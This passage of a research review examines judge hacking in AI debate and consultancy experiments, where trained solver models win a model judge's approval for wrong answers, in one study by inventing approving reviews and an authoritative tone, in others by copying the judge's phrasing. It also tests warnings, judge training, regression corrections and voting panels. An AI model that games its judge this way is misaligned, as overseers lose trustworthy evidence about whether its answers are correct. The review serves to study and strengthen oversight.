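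Wang looked at 220 answers that the solver's judge had accepted but the answer checker had marked wrong, 20 from each of 11 pairings of solver and judge. A language model classified the first error in each. In 127 answers the solver had set the problem up wrongly, for example by leaving out a step. In 54 it had made an arithmetic mistake, and in 28 it had misread a quantity. Most of the remaining 11 were correct or defensible.

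In one example, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 8 and Quincy draws 28. The solver correctly worked out each number but added them up to 31 instead of 41. It didn't appeal to the judge or cite any authority. The largest Qwen judge, which was the hardest to deceive, accepted the wrong answer.

Greater length didn't explain why the judges accepted wrong answers either. Solutions generally grew longer during training, but for any given judge, the wrong answers it accepted were usually shorter than the wrong answers it rejected. With the middle-sized Qwen judge, the accepted wrong answers averaged 124 tokens and the rejected ones 146.

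Wang describes the accepted answers as fluent and confident, but did not measure whether they became more fluent or confident during training. The solvers had written fluent wrong answers from the start. Before training, the smaller solver gave two wrong answers to a problem asking for a town's population, and the judge rejected one and accepted the other. During training, the solver gave another wrong answer to the same problem, with two mistakes and the wrong name for a town, and it scored higher than both earlier answers. Training may therefore have mostly taught the solver to produce more of the wrong answers that its judge already tended to accept.

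One sign of a learned style appeared with the smaller Llama judge. Some solvers dropped the answer format they had practised and began to write "The answer is", a phrase common in Llama's own writing. In one of these runs, the judge accepted 95% of wrong answers in the new format and 81% of those in the old one. Wang found this difference only after looking through the results, and it comes from a single run, but it resembles the bias towards lists in *Auditing the Judge*.

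### Which judges are harder to hack

Wang measured how much each judge weakened by comparing the share of wrong answers it rejected before and after training. With the smaller solver, the middle-sized Qwen judge's rejection rate fell by four fifths, from about 73% to 14%. The largest Qwen judge's rate fell by a little over a third, from 84% to 53%.

Within each family of models, the larger judge lost a smaller share of its rejections. Size was a poor predictor across families, since among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Qwen lost 37% of its rejections, Llama 67% and OLMo-2 85%. Judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones before training generally lost less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings.

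Kenton's group emphasise the gap between judge and solver, and expect judge hacking to be worst when the judge is the weaker of the two. Wang tested whether this gap or the judge's own ability matters more. In one comparison, the smaller solver had a judge about six times its size, and the larger solver had a better judge about five times its size. The first judge's rejections fell by half about 3.5 times sooner than the second's, but should have taken at least as long to do so if the gap were what mattered.

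A judge that is much more capable than the model it supervises may still be easy to hack if it is not very good at finding mistakes. However, 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one of the judges was smaller than its solver, and it could solve the problems about equally well. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the usual problem in oversight, where the judge has much less knowledge than the model.

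### Why the models learned different things

Kenton's solver invented approving readers, while Wang's solvers simply made mistakes. One possible reason is that the judges worked differently. Wang's judges answered only yes or no, whereas Kenton's judge wrote out an evaluation and could take its wording from the solver's commentary, much as Hwang's judges repeated persuasive language when they reasoned step by step.

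The published prompt for Kenton's solver also mentions a critic called Bob and a judge who may be less capable, which could have led the solver to speak for them. Wang's prompt mentions neither, and a 256-token limit left little room for commentary. Perhaps most importantly, Wang's judges accepted many wrong answers to begin with, so training already rewarded ordinary mistakes and put less pressure on the solver to develop a better trick.

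If that is right, style cues should matter more as judges get better at finding mistakes, because the easier ways to win approval stop working. But a better judge may also be less impressed by style, and neither experiment tested this directly. If a judge still accepted plainly worded versions of the wrong answers that won approval late in training, making it less sensitive to style would help little.

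## Tests of instructions and warnings to judges

Telling a judge to disregard style sometimes works. When Yin and colleagues warned three model judges about fake citations, the judges made about half as many mistakes, but similar warnings about length and formatting did not help. In the 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues, a model persuaded its judge even though the researchers had told the judge to ignore persuasive language. The evidence on people is weaker because it comes from judges who noticed manipulative rhetoric without being warned about it.

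### Discounting and general suspicion

A warning may make a judge more skeptical of all arguments without making the judge more accurate. Suppose a consultancy judge accepts 85% of correct arguments and 60% of wrong ones. If half of the arguments are correct, the judge is right 62.5% of the time. After a warning, the judge accepts 70% of correct arguments and 45% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects more wrong arguments but also more correct ones, and is still right 62.5% of the time.

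A judge who discounts style still responds to the evidence. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this for a case in which half of the consultants write in a polished style and half write plainly. Each cell gives the share of correct arguments the judge accepts, followed by the share of wrong arguments the judge accepts.

| Consultants | No warning | General suspicion | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
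| Polished | 95% / 75% | 80% / 60% | 75% / 45% |
| Plain | 75% / 45% | 60% / 30% | 75% / 45% |
| All | 85% / 60% | 70% / 45% | 75% / 45% |
| Judge's accuracy | 62.5% | 62.5% | 65% |

General suspicion lowers every acceptance rate by 15 points, so polish still raises acceptance of correct arguments by 20 points and of wrong ones by 30. A model trained on these verdicts would still learn to write polished arguments. If judges instead discount polish itself, accuracy rises only slightly, but polish is no longer rewarded.

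A warning can lead a judge to discount style or to become suspicious of arguments in general. Both kinds of judge accept 45% of wrong arguments overall, so researchers need to look at plain arguments to tell them apart. A judge who discounts style accepts plain arguments as often as before the warning, while a suspicious judge accepts fewer.

A debate judge has to choose a side, so doubting both sides equally does not change the choice. In the earlier ferry example, judges chose the fuel leak 80% of the time when its side used jargon and 60% of the time when the bad-weather side did. If judges fully discounted the jargon, both figures would be 70%. But they could overcorrect and treat jargon as a sign of deceit. They might then choose the fuel leak 60% of the time when its side used jargon and 80% when the other side did, a bias as large as before but in the opposite direction.

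If a researcher gave jargon only to the wrong side, accuracy would rise from 60% to 70% with perfect discounting and to 80% with overcorrection, so overcorrection would look like the better result.

### People who noticed the rhetoric

Liu and colleagues asked the judges in the detective-story debates, after they had given their verdicts, whether they had noticed any biased arguing. Of those who read a debate with manipulative rhetoric, 55% said they had, compared with 49% of those who read a plain debate. Many judges therefore seem to have had only a vague impression of bias.

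Of the 297 judges who read a debate with rhetoric, 88 (30%) identified the side that used it. Only 33 (11%) also picked the right kind of rhetoric from a list of descriptions. Verbosity was the easiest to recognise, but only 21% of the judges who saw it identified both the side and the type, compared with 8% for jargon.

Judges who identified the side using rhetoric chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = 0.014). Both sides used rhetoric about equally often, so judges unaffected by it would choose the side using it about 50% of the time. On this comparison, the judges who spotted the rhetoric seem to have resisted it.

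The comparison is misleading, however, because "everyone else" combines two very different groups. The published counts allow us to separate them.

| What the judge reported | Judges | Chose the side with the rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed bias and identified the right side | 88 | 48% |
| Noticed bias but did not identify the right side | 76 | 80% |
| Noticed no bias | 133 | 53% |

Judges who correctly identified the side with the rhetoric as biased chose it only about 5 points less often than judges who noticed no bias, and that gap could easily be chance. Most of the difference comes from the 76 judges who noticed bias but did not attribute it to that side. Many of them may have chosen the side with the rhetoric and then decided that its opponent was biased.

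Judges who identified the right side were about as accurate as those who didn't (52% and 51%). This doesn't mean that recognising rhetoric is useless, because the side accusing the real culprit used it as often as the other side did. A judge who ignored it would therefore lose about as many correct verdicts as they gained.

Judges who were more familiar with the kind of rhetoric used in their debate were also just as likely as other judges to choose the side using it (odds ratio 1.00 per point on a seven-point scale, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.14). Experience of judging or taking part in debates did not consistently protect judges either. Those with moderate experience of judging debates chose the side with the rhetoric somewhat more often than those with little or a lot, but this may be due to chance (p = 0.08).

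### Why these results do not test a warning

Liu and her co-authors asked about bias only after the verdict, so that the question would not prompt judges to look for it. As a result, we can't tell whether noticing the rhetoric helped judges resist it. Judges may have rejected a side for other reasons and called it biased afterwards, as the 80% figure suggests. Careful readers may also be better at both spotting and resisting rhetoric.

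The result for familiarity doesn't show that a warning would fail. Someone may know that jargon impresses people but forget this while reading about a "localized temporal inconsistency", and a warning just before the debate might remind them.

To test whether a warning reduces the effect of rhetoric, researchers would have to warn a random half of the judges. They would need a large sample because the rhetoric shifted verdicts by only 8.6 points. I estimate that an 80% chance of detecting the warning's effect would require about 1,000 judges if the warning eliminated the shift, and about 4,000 if it halved it.

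All the judges received general guidance before the main debate. They judged a short practice debate and read feedback on how to compare the two sides' evidence and reasoning. The rhetoric still affected their verdicts. The guidance may have reduced its effect, but the study had no group without guidance for comparison.

### Checklists and explicit criteria

Liu's group suggest using remedies from the courts, namely checklists and the structured consideration of several factors. They cite research on professional judges that proposed these measures, and report that the measures made different judges' decisions more alike.

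Judges can become more consistent without becoming less biased. Suppose one judge accepts 90% of polished arguments and another accepts 50%, while both accept 50% of plain ones. A checklist that led both to accept 70% of polished arguments would remove the difference between the judges, but polished arguments would still have an average advantage of 20 points.

For debates, Liu and colleagues propose asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they choose a side. They have not tested this, but one result is encouraging. Among judges who explained their verdicts in debates with rhetoric, only 2 of the 8 who relied mainly on an inconsistency in someone's story chose the side with the rhetoric, compared with 119 of the other 188. But eight judges is a very small sample, and all eight had the story that judges found easiest. Judges who relied on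 physical evidence, a much larger group, were not protected against the rhetoric.

The wording of the criteria also matters. Liu's group checked their debates with a scoring guide that gave marks for confident delivery. A developer who gave judges this guide would be telling them to reward a style cue.

According to Liu and colleagues, earlier research found that AI labels, generic warnings and information about sources were not enough to help ordinary readers distinguish persuasive presentation from sound reasoning. A warning about a style cue could also make judgments worse if some judges already distrust that cue. In the mock trial by Cooper and colleagues, jargon seemed to help an expert with outstanding credentials but hurt one with modest credentials. Telling jurors to be wary of jargon might therefore reduce their bias toward the first expert but increase their bias against the second.

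### Telling a judge which quotations to trust

Khan and colleagues' model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to, but a more specific instruction worked. To test different versions of the instruction, the researchers used debates on 150 questions. They relabeled the wrong side's verified quotations as unverified in some transcripts and the correct side's in others.

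With the early instructions, the judge was about equally accurate whichever side had the unverified quotations, so it was apparently ignoring whether quotations were marked as verified. The researchers then explained the quotation system more explicitly and added advice about it to the judge's reasoning instructions. After that, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were unverified and low when the correct side's were.

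The drop in accuracy is a good sign here. The correct side's quotations were genuine, but a judge who cannot open the story cannot know this and should trust a quotation less if it is marked as unverified. Because the researchers altered both sides' quotations, they could also tell that the judge was responding to the marks rather than becoming more suspicious of one answer.

This task is easier than ignoring style, because the software labels each quotation for the judge, while nothing labels a sentence that is persuasive only because it is fluent. The label is also informative, whereas with style cues the judge usually has to disregard something uninformative. To control for length and speaking order, Khan's group limited the number of words and judged each debate twice, with the sides in opposite orders, rather than relying on instructions.

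### "Ignore persuasive language"

Kenton and colleagues put the instruction "Ignore persuasive language" in the judge's prompt for the baseline and for debates with or without a reply from the solver. In debates with a reply, they also told the judge to ignore the order of the arguments.

Every set-up included the instruction, so we can't tell whether it reduced judge hacking. It did not prevent judge hacking, because the solver in the baseline still won approval for wrong answers by inventing reviews and using an authoritative tone. The instruction also can't explain why debate worked better than the baseline, since both included it.

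The instructions may have failed because a judge has to recognise persuasive language before it can ignore it. The solver's imaginary reviews went through the mathematics step by step, so they may have looked like real checks. The judge's instructions also stayed the same throughout training, while the solver kept changing. If an instruction covers only some kinds of persuasion, training can favour the others.

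Under a more concrete rule in the same prompts, the judge should count a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced theorem or other outside result without proving it. This rule should be easier to apply because a judge can check whether a proof is present without deciding how persuasive a passage is. Kenton's group also warned the judge that the solver might cite results that don't exist.

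Kenton and colleagues do not list inventing theorems among the tricks the solver learned, as we would expect if the rule worked. But they did not train a solver without the rule, and such a solver might not have learned this trick either. The rule may also lead the judge to reject a correct solution that cites a genuine theorem.

In the debates, the researchers also told the judge to assess the critic's claims critically and that the critic had instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions. In fact, the critic's default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, although by late in training it rarely did. Warning the judge about only one side may protect correct solutions from a bluffing critic, but it may also make the judge too slow to accept a valid objection.

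### Naming the cue

Yin and colleagues compared judges with and without specific warnings. Their ordinary prompt already included a general warning, "You should avoid any potential bias", but fake citations still often misled all three judges. Each specific warning described one bias and explained why it was a mistake. For fake authority, they told the judge that citations and academic jargon do not make an answer more correct, that a casual or unsure answer may be right, and that it should "ignore the style, tone, and presence or absence of references".

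They also tested a second method, in which the judge reviewed its own verdict:

1. The judge chooses an answer using the ordinary prompt.
2. The same model reads the question, the answers and its choice, along with a description of one bias. It then reasons step by step about whether that bias influenced the choice.
3. The judge reads this analysis and chooses again.

The table shows the combined mistakes of the three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4. Each judge gave 500 verdicts per cue, so there were 1,500 verdicts for each cue.

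| Style cue | Mistakes with the ordinary prompt | With a specific warning | With a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake authority | 495 | 259 | 338 |
| Confident wording | 79 | 43 | 41 |
| Length | 173 | 175 | 70 |
| Formatting | 80 | 89 | 44 |

Specific warnings nearly halved judges' mistakes with fake authority and confident wording. They made no real difference for length, and mistakes with formatting rose slightly for every judge, by at most four each. Hwang's group also got mixed results when they told a judge to ignore attempts at persuasion.

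Yin and colleagues also tested three other biases, such as a preference for the majority's opinion. Across all seven biases and three judges, specific warnings improved the results in 13 of 21 cases and worsened them in 7. Reviews improved the results in every case except gpt-oss-120b's sensitivity to the order of the answers.

### Where a review fails

Warnings against fake authority were more effective than reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 mistakes with the ordinary prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them and the review corrected 28, but the warning also caused about 3 new mistakes.

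In a typical failure, the judge recognised that the evidence was bad but did not change its verdict. One question asked what link Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. The correct answer hesitantly denied any link between the vaccine and autism, while the wrong answer said Wakefield had documented one. The judge chose the wrong answer. In its review, it noted that the paper was fraudulent and the journal had retracted it, yet concluded that its choice was unbiased because the wrong answer addressed the question more directly.

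The judge had a point, since the question assumes that the paper confirmed something. But the example also shows a weakness of the method, which asked the judge to decide whether it had been biased. It would have been more useful to ask whether the answer was true. The researchers had also told the judge to report bias only on clear evidence, which probably made it more likely to defend its first choice.

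Judges did not seem to favour a verdict because it was their own. When Yin's group told Claude that another model had made the original choice, the results changed by less than one percentage point for every bias.

### Whether the gain comes from longer reasoning

A review for length and formatting may help because it gives the judge another chance to work through the problem and find the mistake, rather than because it reduces bias. In both tests, the judges compared solutions to mathematics problems, and the ordinary prompt told them to give only their choice. Yin and colleagues did not test a review that only asked the judge to check the mathematics again.

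However, the researchers varied how much they told Claude about the bias, and the results suggest that more reasoning is not the whole explanation. A review that mentioned only "any systematic bias" reduced its mistakes with longer answers from 30 to 26. Mistakes fell to 7 when the researchers named length as the possible bias, and to 11 when they described all seven biases without hinting which one applied.

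The researchers conclude that a general review is nearly as effective as a specific one. That is true for some biases, such as those towards answer order and positive language, but not for length. It is also less true for fake authority, where the general review left 96 mistakes and the specific one left 78. A developer who doesn't know which cue a debater will use could name all the known ones. This would not help much against a cue nobody has thought of, such as the lists in *Auditing the Judge* before researchers discovered their effect.

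Other studies suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on what the judge reasons about. When Hwang's group asked a judge to reason step by step about a solution, it repeated the persuasive language and became more biased. But Kenton's judge was easier to hack when the researchers turned off its hidden reasoning and shortened its response, probably because it could no longer check the mathematics.

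### Reduced, removed or reversed

Yin's warnings reduced the errors caused by fake authority and confident wording but did not eliminate them. Even when warned, Gemma 4 chose the wrong answer in 126 of 500 cases that used fake authority.

We can't tell how much of the improvement came from discounting the cues and how much came from overcorrecting for them. In Yin and colleagues' tests of authority, confidence and formatting, the cue always favoured the wrong answer, so a judge who always chose the less impressive answer would have scored 100%. The judges evidently did not go that far, but some may have started to hold citations or confident wording against an answer.

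To find out whether the warning taught the judge to discount authority or to distrust it, the researchers could add the citations to the correct answer in half of the cases. A judge that discounts authority would be at least as accurate in those cases as it would be without any citations, while a judge that distrusts authority would be less accurate than that.

The distinction would matter in a real debate, where some citations are genuine. If an honest debater writes "See the log, page 31", a judge who can open the log can check the claim, but a judge who follows Yin's warning literally would ignore the reference.

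Yin's group suggest that the warnings work because models already know enough to judge fairly but don't use this knowledge by default. Once these judges stopped relying on the fake citations, they could fall back on what they knew. An oversight judge may not know enough to do the same.

A judge who doesn't know the answer has less to rely on. Suppose the arguments contain no evidence the judge can use, and a fake citation shifts the log-odds by 0.5 towards the wrong answer. The judge will be right 38% of the time. A warning that makes the judge ignore the citation will raise this to 50%, the same as guessing. The warning would still be worthwhile in training, because the citation would no longer earn a reward, but the judge would need better evidence to reward correct answers more often than wrong ones.

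### Judges with different biases

An instruction that helps one judge may not help another. In April 2026, Soumik reported 20 tests of debiasing strategies on five model judges. Five showed a statistically significant benefit, compared with about one expected by chance. Only two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the best strategy varied by judge.

This is unsurprising, because the judges started with different biases. Telling all five not to favour long answers might help the three that did so, but increase Claude Sonnet 4's slight preference for short ones. A developer would therefore have to measure a judge's bias before writing the warning, and again afterwards with the cue on each side.

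## Tests of judge training and corrected verdicts

Training on correct verdicts made an early model judge more accurate, and the statistical correction in *Auditing the Judge* undoes about a third of the changes in preference that presentation causes. Pooling several judges' verdicts removes errors that the judges make independently, but not a shared preference for style. Human judges in the debate studies had plenty of practice, but we can't tell from their accuracy figures whether practice made them less sensitive to style.

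### Practice and feedback for people

In Michael and colleagues' study, judges learned the correct answer after every session. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, also met regularly to go over the debates that had gone wrong.

Some of the advice from these meetings was about getting more evidence, such as asking the consultant for a quotation from a part of the story they hadn't covered. Judges also learned not to believe a speaker just for engaging with them. Responsiveness is close to a style cue, since a dishonest consultant can fake it, and the same meetings advised dishonest consultants to act compliant.

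Asking for more evidence should help a judge tell correct answers from wrong ones, but advice to be less trusting may only make the judge reject more of both. The judges in Michael's study were wary of GPT-4 as a consultant and accepted only 74% of its correct answers. The researchers suggest that catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie gave judges a strong reason to reject its answer, but that judges who caught no lie may still have had doubts.

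We can't tell how much the meetings helped, because the participants already had a lot of experience with debates between people by the time the meetings became regular, and the group's membership changed over the months of the study. Michael's group identifies training judges on questions that exploit cognitive biases as a problem for future work. To test whether such training changes how judges respond to style, researchers could show them plain and polished versions of the same arguments before and after it. If the training improved discernment, polish would affect their verdicts less, and they would still accept plain, correct arguments as often as before.

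Changing the debate procedure might help without any training. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so the opponent had no chance to reply. Michael's group suggest requiring another round in both situations. This could protect judges from a polished opening statement even if they didn't notice that its style was influencing them.

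### Choosing better judges

Michael's judges differed in accuracy. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. Some of the difference was probably luck. If the best two judged 18 debates each, a judge who is normally right 84% of the time would have a 4% chance of a perfect record, and the study had many judges who could have got one by chance.

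Developers usually can't select judges by accuracy, because they don't have the correct answers. Khan and colleagues deliberately selected judges without using correct answers. They trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how often the judges agreed with each other and how well they explained their verdicts.

Selecting judges for agreement could make a style bias worse. If seven out of ten judges fall for jargon, those seven will often agree with each other, so a developer who keeps the judges with the highest agreement will tend to drop the three who resisted. Good explanations from judges are only a partial safeguard, since the judges in Liu's detective-story debates who cited physical evidence were no less likely to choose the side that used rhetoric.

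Khan's judges practised for five weeks on seven batches of questions. Across these batches and the final test, their accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% on debates where they only read the transcript. But the questions, debaters and prompts kept changing, so these figures don't show whether the judges improved.

In one practice batch, the researchers compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Both debaters had the same limits, so any preference for the longer argument would have largely cancelled out. Such a preference is plausible, because 56% of the judges who answered a survey said longer arguments were easier to judge.

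### Early attempts to train model judges

In 2024, Khan's group fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from Michael's human debates. They first removed the human judge's closing comments, which often gave away the answer. One version, trained to give only the letter of the correct answer, became more accurate and matched Claude 2.1, which had no such training.

Another version also learned to imitate the human judge's reasoning, and became less accurate. Khan and colleagues think this is because deliberation is difficult for language models, and imitating people kept the model from learning to do it efficiently. Human reasoning may also contain the judge's biases, which a model would copy.

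The researchers also tried adding solved debates to the judge's prompt. Two to four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six percentage points, but GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse as the number of examples grew. Debates that human judges had got wrong were no more useful as examples than other debates.

These tests do not show that the judges became less sensitive to style. Training on correct answers rewards a judge for using any cue that correlates with them, including the speaker's manner. In Michael's debates, the dishonest debater often took longer to write, so the software hid the delay by releasing both speeches together. If honest debaters also wrote in a recognisable style, GPT-3.5-Turbo could have learned to rely on that style, and an AI debater could learn to imitate it.

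### Training on answers that differ only in style

A more direct approach is to train the judge on controlled variations in style, as in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. In outline, such training can go like this:

1. The developer collects questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one.
2. A language model rewrites one of the answers in a different style, for example with more jargon, without changing its correctness.
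3. The developer makes a matching version in which the other answer has the jargon.
4. Training rewards the judge for choosing the correct answer in both versions.
5. The developer tests the judge on new questions, on style cues left out of the training, and on ordinary answers.

The third step prevents overcorrection. If a developer trained a judge only on attractively written wrong answers, to penalise it for being impressed by them, the judge could learn that attractive answers are usually wrong. Suppose that 80% of the wrong answers in the training data cite a source and only 40% of the correct ones do. Citations are then half as common in correct answers as in wrong ones, so the judge learns to halve the odds that an answer with a citation is correct. Making citations equally common in correct and wrong answers avoids this.

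*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* measures how often a change in style alters a judge's verdict and how accurate the judge is on the original answers. Both figures are necessary because a judge that always chose the first answer would never respond to style but would be right only half the time. The paper also shows that training a model to evaluate answers doesn't automatically solve the problem, since Skywork-Reward-V2, a model built to score answers, was still highly susceptible to several biases.

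*FairJudge* describes a judge trained in three stages. The model first imitates good evaluations, then learns from pairs of better and worse ones, and finally undergoes reinforcement learning. The training aims to make it follow the grading criteria, resist bias and give consistent verdicts whether it scores answers one at a time or compares them. The trained judge agreed more closely with the reference verdicts on several benchmarks. However, following the criteria better could explain this gain, so it doesn't show how much the training reduced the effect of style.

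### Accuracy lost on ordinary answers

A judge that learns to ignore style may become less accurate on ordinary answers. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested model judges on three kinds of programming task and added cues to the prompt, such as claims of authority. Accuracy rose sharply when the cue favoured the correct answer and collapsed when it favoured the wrong one. Training a judge to ignore such cues would prevent the collapse but also remove the gain.

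If the judge in the earlier Bayesian example were trained to ignore tone and had nothing else to go on, correct verdicts would fall from 700 out of 1,000 to 500. A developer who saw this drop might conclude that the training had failed, but the judge would have lost that advantage anyway once debaters learned to sound confident about wrong answers.

The developer should be more concerned if the judge also does worse on pairs of answers written in the same style. Style can't have helped the judge there, so a drop in accuracy would mean the training had damaged its ability to assess content.

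### Correcting verdicts with a regression

Developers who can't retrain a judge can adjust its verdicts instead. *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) described judges that favoured long, fluent answers and overlooked whether they followed instructions. For closed models, the researchers adjusted both the judge's probabilities and its prompt to give superficial quality less weight.

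A regression can estimate how large the adjustment should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge compares 200 pairs of answers and people have already decided which answer in each pair is better. In 100 pairs the better answer is longer, and the judge chooses it 88% of the time. In the other 100 it is shorter, and the judge chooses it 60% of the time. A simple model is:

log-odds of choosing the better answer = quality effect ± length effect

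The sign is plus if the better answer is longer and minus if it is shorter. In log-odds, 88% is 2.0 and 60% is 0.4, so:

quality effect + length effect = 2.0

quality effect − length effect = 0.4

The quality effect is therefore 1.2 and the length effect is 0.8. If both answers were the same length, the judge would choose the better one with log-odds of 1.2, or 77% of the time.

The developer can now correct a new verdict. Suppose the judge gives the longer of two answers a 65% chance of being better, which is 0.6 in log-odds. Subtracting the length effect leaves −0.2, or 45%, so the corrected verdict favors the shorter answer. A full regression would use the actual difference in word count and could add other features, such as the number of headings or bullet points.

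Fitting such a regression requires some human verdicts. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, uses a regression to correct judges that accept answers too readily, and calibrates it on five human-annotated datasets.

*Auditing the Judge* estimates the effects by rewriting answers, then uses a regression to remove them from the verdicts without retraining the judge. According to EconoTimes, this corrected about 31.8% of the shifts in preference caused by bias. If it worked equally well on every feature, the share of choices that GPT-4o reversed after a rewrite into a list would fall from 39.4% to about 27%. The correction also worked across different models. But the 31.8% doesn't count any correct verdicts that the correction made wrong, so it doesn't measure how accuracy on ordinary answers changed.

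### When length carries content

In the worked example, people had already decided which answers were better. Without those judgments, a developer might assume that the judge's whole preference for longer answers was bias. If the longer answer is better in three quarters of the pairs, the same judge will choose it 76% of the time, which is 1.15 in log-odds. The true length effect is only 0.8, so correcting for the full 1.15 would be too much.

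In the ferry debate, the argument for the fuel leak might be longer because it quotes the entry about fuel pressure. Suppose the judge gives it a 70% chance of being right. Subtracting 0.8 from the log-odds lowers that to 51%, which barely preserves the correct verdict, but subtracting 1.15 lowers it to 42%, which overturns the verdict. If a developer used these corrected verdicts as rewards, the honest debater would learn to leave out evidence.

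Estimating the length effect from rewrites avoids some of this problem, because the rewrite is supposed to keep the original's content. But even an accurate average effect can be wrong for a particular argument. If the regression includes only word count, fifty words of padding receive the same correction as a fifty-word quotation from the log. The judges in Soumik's tests could at least tell a complete answer from one he had cut short, so a length correction may remove a distinction that a judge had drawn correctly.

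### When the model finds another cue

A regression also corrects only for the features it includes. Suppose a list adds 0.6 to the log-odds of winning, but the developer corrects only for length. Length then no longer helps an answer win, but lists still do, so training will favour them. Answer lengths may look normal while the model learns to win approval with lists.

Developers can search for cues they have missed. *BiasScope* (2026) automates the search in a loop:

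1. A "teacher" model rewrites answers using known biases, to provoke the judge into revealing others.
2. The researchers test each candidate bias on a separate dataset to see whether it affects the judge's verdicts.
3. They add the biases that do to their list and start again.

Training pushes a model toward whatever raises the judge's approval. A developer would therefore have to search again during training for cues that raise approval, using the model's latest answers. Estimates of a cue's effect based on ordinary answers may also be wrong for the unusual answers that a model produces after thousands of rounds of training.

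The correction, like a warning, has to fit the particular judge, since a length penalty would strengthen Claude Sonnet 4's slight preference for short answers. Switching to a stronger judge would change the size of the bias but probably not remove it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive versions of another company's model, and found that stronger judges showed less verbosity bias but still some.

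### Why pooling can't remove a shared bias

Developers can also ask several judges and take a majority vote. This helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. In the table, every judge is right in 80% of debates, but the source of the errors varies.

| Source of the errors | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge errs independently | 80% | 90% | nearly 100% |
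| Half the errors come from a style that sways every judge | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| All the errors come from a style that sways every judge | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the second row, a polished wrong argument sways every judge in 10% of debates. Adding judges can't correct those verdicts, so accuracy never exceeds 90%. A model trained on the verdicts would still learn the polished style, even though a developer who saw the majority's accuracy rise from 80% to 87% might think that pooling was working well.

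When Khan's group asked GPT-4-Turbo to judge the same debate three times, the majority vote was four percentage points more accurate than a single verdict. Adding more votes did not improve accuracy further. We would expect this if most of the remaining errors were repeated across votes, although style did not necessarily cause them. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point.

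Pooling helped Khan's human judges more. Four to eight people judged each question, and when the researchers weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. There were only 47 questions, so 98% means one mistake. Khan and colleagues don't know whether pooling mainly corrected the judges' mistakes or those of honest debaters who had argued badly.

It also helped in consultancy, perhaps because of how the researchers assigned the answers. For a given question, some judges heard a consultant argue for the correct answer, while others heard one argue for the wrong answer. Combining their verdicts is a little like holding a debate, since the two consultants' styles can partly cancel out.

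### Panels of people and panels of models

Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting produced the most accurate verdicts from people. The groups were right 46% of the time before the debate and 65% afterwards. Most of that gain came from the debate, since individual judges were right 61% of the time after a debate and pooling their votes added only about four points. The percentages imply only 72 groups, so those four points amount to about three verdicts and could easily be chance. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other made no difference. They were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it.

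Voting did not significantly improve accuracy among models. With confidence-weighted votes, panels of three were 53% accurate before the debate and 55% after it, and panels of seven went from 63% to 62%. But this was a difficult test, because all the judges in a panel were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and so probably shared most of their biases. The researchers had also assigned some judges a true belief about the topic and others a false one. In half the panels, judges with the false belief outnumbered the others by one. Since the judges mostly kept to their assigned beliefs, many majorities were bound to be wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence of how voting would work among models without assigned beliefs.

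Mixed panels did better when the judges could discuss the debate. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven drawn from five different models, while accuracy went from 51% to 48% in panels of seven identical models. Judges in the minority often adopted the majority's view, and in the identical panels those with the correct belief did so more often than those with the false one. If a style cue swayed most of a panel, discussion could therefore spread its effect to the rest. Carro's group did not test voting in mixed panels.

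Different models can share biases. *Bias in the Loop* compares two judges, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, that differ in size and training. The cues ranked in almost the same order by how strongly they affected each judge. Both models come from the same developer, so models from different companies may have less in common.

*Chain-of-Models* (2026) uses a second model to audit and correct the first one's verdict instead of giving the two equal votes. No single auditor was best for every bias, so a developer would need to know which bias is present to choose the right one. The developer would not know this if a debater had discovered a new cue.

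### A minority veto

Changing the voting rule can help when judges share a bias. AICET found that its 14 model judges accepted answers too readily. A majority vote reduced the largest error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, but rejecting any answer that at least four judges objected to reduced it to 2.8%.

Suppose, for example, that each of the 14 judges independently rejects 30% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. A majority would reject only 3% of bad answers. Under the four-vote rule, the panel would reject 64% of bad answers and fewer than 1% of good ones. Each judge still accepts too many bad answers, but the judges reject different ones, so a bad answer often gets four votes against it without getting a majority. If a polished answer fooled all 14 judges, neither rule would catch it.

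A veto suits consultancy, where judges can accept or reject a single answer. It would not work in an ordinary debate, because rejecting one side means choosing the other, and either side may have the misleading style.
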